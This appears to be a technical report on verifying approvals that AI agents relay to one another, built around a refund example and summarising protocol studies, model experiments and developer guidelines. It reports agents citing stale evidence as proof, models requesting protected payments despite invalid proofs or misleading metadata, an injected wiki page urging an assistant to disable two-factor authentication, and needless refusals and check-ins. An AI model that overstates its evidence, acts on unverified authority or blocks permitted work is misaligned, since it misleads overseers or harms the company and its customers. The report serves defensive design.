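All ten accepted lies used outdated evidence. For example, the agent cited a test's earlier pass even though the code had since changed and the test had then failed. The receiver can set a maximum age for evidence, but the records can't show that nothing has happened since.

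Another 76 lies received the verdict "accept-unproven", which means the claim rests on the sender's word. A payments agent that treated this verdict as a yes would accept 86 of the 712 lies, or about 12%. A claim that requires proof therefore needs a strict setting that rejects anything unproven.

Of 78 properly supported claims from honest senders, 76 were rated as proven. Typically, a message with one claim is 4 to 6 kilobytes and takes about a millisecond to check. The sender may have to wait a second for the log to update.

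Ghosh alone designed the protocol, the lies and the test. In the first run, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies, and 13 of those had nothing to do with outdated evidence. Ghosh fixed these flaws and added more messages before the final run. The figure of ten therefore shows how the protocol handles known kinds of lies, and the protocol might accept new kinds more often.

### Who can send, who can authorize and who can act

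Proof protects the company only if the payment tool insists on it. Zhu and colleagues recommend drawing three separate maps of a workflow:

- The *communication* map shows who can send messages to whom. The supervisor can send one to the payments agent.
- The *authorization* map lists whose signatures together permit an action. For a refund, this could be the finance manager alone, or any two of three managers.
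- The *execution* map shows which agents can request an action from which tool, and whether the tool checks the proof before it acts.

Being able to send a message or call a tool does not give an agent the authority to approve or carry out an action. For example, the supervisor can deliver an approval that it has no right to give, and the payments agent can request a payment that the tool then refuses.

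The authorization map yields a simple measure, the *authority cut*:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all Q in 𝒬ₓ

𝒬ₓ is the list of groups whose signatures can authorize action x, and |Q| is the number of signers in group Q. The cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to produce a valid proof of a false claim. It is 1 if the finance manager can approve alone and 2 if any two of three managers can approve together. This assumes that each signer has separate credentials and that honest signers don't sign unsupported claims. If one administrator can reset all three managers' passwords, an attacker needs to control only that administrator.

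Zhu and colleagues tested the maps in invented workflows with four models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick. The clearest result comes from 48 tasks where some requests came with an invalid proof. When the proof was invalid, GPT-5.4 requested the protected action 0.8% of the time and Claude never did, but Nemotron did 52.1% of the time and Llama 54.2%. The tool carried out none of these requests, because ordinary code checked every proof. A company that measured only completed payments wouldn't see how often its agent attempted a wrong one.

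Describing the sender to the model was much less reliable. Nemotron chose the protected action on half of the false claims when they were unsigned, on none when the text presented a verified source, and on 83% when the text contained irrelevant metadata in the same format. With the verified source, Nemotron also acted less often on true claims, so it was less likely to act overall but no better at recognizing false claims.

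A message's route made little difference when its text stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons showed an effect of at least 10 percentage points that was distinguishable from chance. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the difference in wrong actions between two routes ranged from 33 points fewer for GPT-5.4 to 7 points more for Llama. This suggests that rewriting matters more than distance, though the second test changed the route and the text together.

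The proof check fails once an attacker controls enough signers. In a test with Llama, the tool then carried out every false action, but it carried out none when the attacker controlled fewer signers. Requiring more signers can also block legitimate work. In another test with a two-of-three rule, Claude took the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified.

All of these tasks were synthetic, and only Llama qualified for the signer test just described, partly because it had behaved as expected in a pilot. An attempt to test all three maps together failed because agents that forwarded messages broke the required format. The study therefore supports keeping the maps separate, but doesn't measure how well a complete system would work.

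### The refund, field by field

A complete design for order 4417 could combine Ghosh's message format with a few lookups. Suppose the approval application passes the manager's authenticated answers to the signer, and the payment system won't pay without a valid message. Ghosh's example has fields for the amount and the order, and the company adds fields for the destination card and an idempotency key.

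| Field | Value for order 4417 | What the payment system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | From the supervisor to the payments agent | The signer signed for this sender, and the receiver is the right agent |
| Time and one-time number | The signer sets both | The message is at most five minutes old and the number is new |
| Request | Refund 240,000 cents on order 4417 to the original card, with the key "refund-4417-1" | Every field is present and has the right type |
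| Grant | The manager permits the supervisor to request exactly this refund until 5 p.m., and not to pass the permission on | The signer issued the grant, it is still in force, and the request matches it |
| Approval claim | The manager approved this request, with three log records as evidence | The records are in the log, belong together, and led to this grant |
| Accompanying text | "The goods are back" | Nothing, so this remains the supervisor's word |
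| Signature | Covers all the other fields | Nobody has changed the message |

In the logic of "says", the payment system must now assume that the signer, rather than the supervisor, reports the manager's decisions correctly. This is an improvement only if the signer runs where the agents can't control it. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, grants and log records.

Just before paying, the payment system also checks the approval's current status, the warehouse entry and the ledger. These lookups are necessary because the message can't stop every false claim:

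| What went wrong | Does the message check stop it? | What else stops it? |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor took "I'll look at it this afternoon" as a yes | Yes, because no grant exists | The approval lookup |
| The manager approved only $240 | Yes, because the request doesn't match the grant | The approval lookup |
| The manager approved reading a file that the supervisor had named "refund-4417-approved" | Yes, because the log records show what the call was | The approval lookup |
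| Someone resends the supervisor's message | Yes, because the one-time number isn't new | The idempotency key |
| The supervisor sends a new message for the same refund | No, because the grant is still in force | The idempotency key and the ledger |
| The manager withdrew the approval at noon | No, because this version of the protocol can't revoke grants | The approval lookup |
| The goods never came back | No, because the protocol has no claim type for returned goods | The warehouse lookup, unless a worker scanned an empty box |

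Ghosh's protocol limits grants to 24 hours partly because it can't revoke them. It also has only four types of claim, which cover tests, approvals, contact with a web host and written files. An agent could prove that it had contacted the warehouse's server, but not what the server sent back. To prove a return, the company would need a new claim type with exact rules for checking it.

The approval lookup catches every false claim in the table about the manager's decision. If one company runs both the approval application and the payment system, a lookup at the moment of payment is probably enough, and far simpler to build than signed messages. Signed messages are more useful if the payments agent can't reach the application, or if the company needs evidence it can show others later.

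In either case, the check belongs in the payment system. The company shouldn't depend on the payments agent to refuse, since some models often request an action even when its proof is invalid. The company must also close any other route to the money, such as an old refund tool that skips the check.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature can establish that A says s, but not that A controls s. For example, the payments agent may be certain that a message came from the supervisor and still have no reason to believe the supervisor's claims about the warehouse.

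A signature also doesn't show that the manager understood the request. A tired manager who approves a request without reading it produces the same valid signature as one who reviews it carefully.

Passing these checks also doesn't show that the action is wise. The manager may not have known that the customer had reported the same fault on six earlier orders. The refund would still match the grant, the records would be genuine, and every check would succeed. Likewise, an attacker who takes over the supervisor can request anything its grants allow.

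Models can still mistake authentication for evidence. In an experiment on 24 tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated sender that had delegated authority. When the sender was authenticated, Claude and Nemotron chose the protected action on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often. They also chose it more often on true claims, by similar amounts, so authentication made them more willing to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

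Ghosh suggests that the harness attach the result of each check to the claim before the model reads it. The payments agent would then see that the manager's approval is proven, but that it has only the supervisor's word that the goods were returned.

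## What should an agent do when it cannot check?

Suppose the supervisor reports that the finance manager approved the $2,400 refund on order 4417, but the approval application is down for the afternoon and no signed message came with the report. The payments agent can pay now, hold the refund, or look for another way to check, such as having a colleague phone the manager. The best choice depends on how likely the report is to be true, what a wrong payment would cost, and how much time and effort a check would take.

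### Comparing the three choices

Let p be the probability that the reported approval is real, and c the cost of a reliable check. B is the gain from acting if the approval is real, compared with holding. For a refund, B isn't the $2,400, which goes to the customer, but what the company gains by paying promptly, such as fewer complaints and less staff time. L is the loss from acting if the approval isn't real. On average, the choices yield:

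- Acting unchecked: pB − (1 − p)L
- Checking first, and acting only if the approval is real: pB − c
- Holding: 0

The table uses p = 0.97, B = $30 and c = $5, and assumes that the company loses the full amount of any refund the manager didn't approve.

| Choice | $2,400 refund | $40 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Act unchecked | −$42.90 | $27.90 |
| Check first | $24.10 | $24.10 |
| Hold | $0 | $0 |

The agent should check the large refund and pay the small one without checking. Acting unchecked costs an average of (1 − p)L in wrong payments, and checking costs c, so a check is worthwhile when (1 − p)L is greater than c. With these numbers, the agent should check when the possible loss, L, exceeds about $167.

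If the agent cannot check at all, it has to choose between acting and holding. Acting is better only if the potential loss is below pB/(1 − p), or $970, so the agent should still hold the $2,400 refund. Usually, though, the agent can check if it waits. If the approval application will be back online by evening and the delay costs $2, checking first still yields $22.10.

### What the numbers assume

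A probable approval isn't permission, so the company has to authorize its agents in advance to pay on a reported approval, up to some limit. The formula helps it choose the limit. The company should also estimate p from past cases, because a persuasive message could raise the agent's own estimate.

Those past cases may not resemble the current one. Someone who fakes an approval has more to gain from a large refund, so reports about large refunds may be less reliable than the 97% average. If p is 0.90 for a $2,400 refund, paying without checking loses $213 on average.

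L also doesn't have to equal the payment. If the customer really returned the goods, the company owes the money anyway, and paying without approval costs it little. An average is a poor guide when one mistake could ruin the company. The company can absorb thirty wrong $40 refunds but may not survive the deletion of its only order database, however unlikely that deletion is.

Finally, the formula assumes a perfect check. If the check misses a share m of the false approvals, checking first yields pB − (1 − p)mL − c. A check that misses one in ten would reduce the large refund's result from $24.10 to $16.90, which is still much better than paying without checking.

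### When two messages count as one report

A second message reporting the approval can make it more likely that the approval is real, depending on where the message came from. Suppose the manager has approved 800 of 1,000 refunds. The supervisor correctly reports an approval for 97% of those 800 and wrongly reports one for 12% of the other 200. That makes 776 true reports and 24 false ones, so p, the probability that a reported approval is real, is 776/800, or 97%.

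Suppose a second agent looks up each approval itself, with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the supervisor's. It would confirm about 753 of the 776 true reports and about 3 of the 24 false ones. When both agents report an approval, p rises to 99.6%, and paying $2,400 unchecked yields about $21 on average.

If the second agent only read the supervisor's message and repeated it, it would confirm all 800 reports, including the 24 false ones. The probability that a confirmed report is true would stay at 97%. Paying would still lose $42.90 on average, but a payments agent that counted the copy as separate evidence would expect to gain $21.

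Two agents can also rely on some of the same evidence. If both read the approval log, the second could catch the first one's reading mistake but not a false entry in the log. When a handoff doesn't show where its reports came from, the payments agent should count them all as a single report.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Developers also give their models written rules about whose word to accept. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) on January 21 and uses it in training. *Claude's Constitution* defines *principals* as the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to. These are Anthropic, *operators* (usually companies that build products on Claude) and users.

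When one Claude supervises others, it acts as their operator or user, and it should treat anything they return, including instructions, as information rather than commands. If the payments agent were a Claude subagent, the supervisor's "issue the refund" would be an instruction from a principal. Claude should treat an operator's instructions like those of a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager", and give them less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do.

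This doesn't establish whether the supervisor's claim about the finance manager is true. The constitution discusses a similar case, in which a user's message contains text that supposedly comes from the operator or Anthropic. Unless Claude can verify the source, it should be wary of giving that text more than a user's level of trust. It can be less wary of instructions to be more cautious. For example, if the operator has allowed swearing and an unverified instruction in the operator's name forbids it, Claude can stop swearing, because it would do so if a user asked.

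In the refund case, the agent can therefore readily accept an unverified "the manager wants this refund on hold" but should be wary of "the manager approved it". The decision rule supports this, since wrongly holding the refund costs $30 and wrongly paying it costs $2,400. But following a false restriction can also do damage, for example if someone uses fake holds to stop refunds to every customer.

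Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best overall response to them. The exercise is meant for judging how people might misuse a request, but it works equally well for honest mistakes. If 1,000 supervisors each reported that a $2,400 refund had been approved, and 97% were right, paying them all would gain $29,100 on the real approvals and lose $72,000 on the others. This is the earlier calculation multiplied by 1,000.

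Two other points in the constitution favor trusting what people tell Claude, but neither helps much with a payment. Someone who gives false context takes on part of the responsibility for the harm, though blaming the supervisor wouldn't recover the $2,400. Claude also doesn't have to act as the last safeguard against misuse, but the agent can rely on other safeguards only if the payment system checks approvals.

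### What OpenAI tells its models

The Model Spec of October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives no authority to instructions in tool messages or in text written by a model unless someone with authority delegates it, for example by telling the agent to follow a certain web page. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, that edition also clarified that a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority. Doing so must fit what the user intended and avoid unintended side effects, so this allowance gives little support for a payment that the manager may never have approved.

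If it's unclear where an instruction came from, the assistant should ask the user before taking any potentially harmful action. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page. An attacker has edited the page, adding instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The user delegated authority to the page, but the assistant should still notice that the instructions are suspicious and ask before changing anything.

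OpenAI also requires an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which covers what the agent may do, which costs and side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. For example, before booking anything for a business trip to London, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline and asks the user to confirm them. Only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope, even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. Subagents must work within the same scope and obey later changes, including requests to stop.

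The scope rule gives the payments agent a clear answer if the company has limited refunds on reported approvals to $150. The supervisor then can't raise the limit to $2,400, however good its reasons.

OpenAI published newer editions of the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of the changes mention principles for teenagers and the handling of false or unsupported premises, among others, but not approvals that one agent relays to another.

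### Where the two sets of rules leave gaps

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat text that subagents send back as information rather than commands. They differ more on what a supervisor can permit. Anthropic gives a supervising Claude the authority of an operator or user and relies on the subagent's judgment about unusual instructions. OpenAI's scope rule is stricter because a supervisor can't expand what the original user or developer agreed to.

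But a subagent several steps down needs a way to recognize the original user's approval, and OpenAI's scope rule doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. A harness may also deliver the supervisor's message in the *user* role, which would give the message a user's authority. Anthropic's rule about supervisors likewise depends on the subagent being able to identify its supervisor.

The finance manager doesn't fit clearly into either scheme. The manager may never have written to the payments agent or built any part of it, and so may be neither its user nor its developer. The manager's authority comes from company policy, and the agent has no information about that policy unless someone provides it. OpenAI requires confirmation before "potentially costly actions" but doesn't specify an amount.

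A company can use the agent's instructions to fill these gaps, and both developers tell their models to follow such instructions within limits. It could write: "Only the finance manager can approve refunds. Confirm each approval in the approval application. If the application is unavailable, you may rely on the supervisor's report to refund up to $150 to the original card, but you must hold any larger refund."

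The payment system should enforce the same limit, because both developers acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

### Options between paying and refusing

The agent can ask the manager directly. It should use a contact address from the company directory, not one from the supervisor's message, and state the amount, order and destination account. A vague "Can I go ahead?" could get a yes from a manager who is thinking of a different refund. AWS recommends that reviewers also see the agent's reasoning, the data behind the request and the possible consequences. The data is the most useful of these, because in Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, approvers who believed an agent's false explanation let more attacks through.

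The agent can also do the part of the job that it can undo. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back. For the refund, the agent could set the money aside and draft a message to the customer. It shouldn't send the message, because the customer would reasonably rely on a promise of $2,400.

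OpenAI prefers steps the agent can reverse over steps the user would have to reverse. If a step can't be reversed, the agent should first back up the data or do a dry run, and keep a record of its actions and how to repair any damage. Reversible steps can still be expensive, though. Making an order database read-only is easy to undo, but the company can't take orders while it is read-only.

The agent can also prepare the refund and let the manager release it. In one design that AWS describes, the workflow creates a one-time code, sends it to the approval application and pauses. The application shows the request to the manager, then uses the code to send the manager's decision back to the workflow. Because the manager decides directly, it no longer matters whether the supervisor's report was true. If the application is down, the refund can wait until it's back.

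The agent might also pay a smaller amount now. If the company allows partial refunds, paying $100 before the check risks an average loss of only $3, and the agent can pay the other $2,300 once the manager confirms. The $100 limit has to apply to the whole order, or the agent could pay the full amount in 24 installments before the manager confirms.

These options work best if the agent considers them before it starts. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through. Before an agent moves customer accounts to a new system, it should confirm that it may delete the old ones afterward. Otherwise it could leave customers split between two systems while it waits for an answer.

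Whatever it chooses, the agent should report exactly what it did and what is still unresolved, for example, "I have prepared the refund but not sent it. I am waiting for the finance manager to confirm." If it reports only that it has handled the refund, the supervisor may tell the customer that the money is on its way.

### What too much checking costs

Checking everything can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose the company spends $5 to check each of 1,000 refunds of $40. It spends $5,000 to prevent about 30 wrong payments totaling $1,200, a net loss of $3,800. If the refunds were $2,400 each, the same checks would prevent $72,000 in wrong payments.

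Work can also stop if the approver is away. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that agents may wait indefinitely if nobody sets a time limit. It recommends sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. AWS says elsewhere that this default is typically to block the action.

Holding an action isn't always safe. Suppose an agent receives an unverified report that the security team wants a stolen password disabled. If the report is true, acting prevents $5,000 in damage (B). If it's false, acting locks an employee out for an hour, at a cost of $50 (L). Acting is therefore better than holding whenever the probability p that the report is true is above about 1%. The agent should disable the password and then check. However, anyone who can write to the agent could use false reports to lock people out repeatedly,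 so the company should limit how often the agent can disable passwords on unverified reports.

Needless refusals are also a problem. Warnings made Hu's monitors block many safe actions. Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe" and lists unnecessary check-ins during simple tasks among the faults Claude should avoid.

Too many requests also make each check less reliable. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything. In Anthropic's experiment, the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% late in it. If a manager caught 17% of false approvals, each check of a $2,400 refund would prevent an average loss of about $12. At 5%, it would prevent only $3.60, less than its $5 cost. The testers were judging computer commands, and a manager would probably be better at recognizing a refund they had never approved.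 Still, checking many small refunds could make the manager less likely to catch a large wrong one.

Software doesn't get tired in this way. If looking up an approval costs 10 cents instead of $5, it is worth doing whenever the possible loss is above about $3.30. The company should therefore automate the lookup for nearly every refund and ask the manager only when the lookup fails or returns an unclear result.

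### Ranking actions by impact and reversibility

AWS recommends sorting actions into three tiers. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions without asking anyone, and medium-risk actions with a notice to the staff who run the system. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval. A gateway enforces the tiers before the agent acts, and an automatic filter removes requests that break company policy, so reviewers see mainly the unclear cases.

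Fixed software rules should determine each request's tier. AWS advises against leaving this to a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker's message could cause it to classify the request as low-risk. The rules can use the type of action and the resource it affects, along with signs of trouble such as an unusual hour or a sudden increase in requests.

The two AWS guides could treat a $40 refund differently. The baseline described earlier puts every financial transaction under its stricter approval requirements, while the three-tier scheme could allow a small refund with a notice. At p = 0.97, the decision rule favors the notice. For the online retailer, the tiers might look like this:

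| Tier | Actions | What the agent does if it can't confirm an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Looking up an order, drafting a refund | Continues, because these actions need no approval |
| Notify | Refunds of up to $150 per order to the original card, with a total of at most $1,500 a day | Pays and notifies the finance team |
| Approve | Larger refunds, refunds to a new account, deletion of data | Prepares the action and holds it |

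The $150 limit is a little below the $167 at which a $5 check starts to pay for itself. If someone takes over the supervisor, 97% is no longer a realistic estimate, and the daily total then limits what the attacker can take through this tier to $1,500 a day. A card refund can be hard to recover, but a notice can help the finance team spot a run of suspicious payments and stop the next ones.

A company can also let a manager approve a type of routine action once, so that the agent can take later actions of that type without asking again. AWS recommends limiting each such permission to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it easy to review and withdraw. High-risk actions should be excluded or need regular reconfirmation. A permission for "all refunds" would let the agent issue even the largest refund without human review.

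AWS rates the risk of going without these practices as high, but neither guide includes measurements of how well they work. Anthropic's experiment supports one reason for using tiers, approval fatigue, but doesn't show that they would have helped the testers catch more. A bad set of tiers could make things worse by letting dangerous actions through without review while harmless ones wait for approval.

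A company can test its own tiers. It can add fake requests to the approval queue, set up so that no money moves, and count how many the manager catches. It can also check a random sample of the small refunds that agents paid on a supervisor's report. If 6 of 200 reported approvals turn out to be false, the best estimate of p is 97%, but the true share of false reports could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The right limit for paying without a $5 check would then be between about $80 and $360. The company should start with a limit near $80, below the one in the table, and raise it only if further samples show that the reports are reliable enough.
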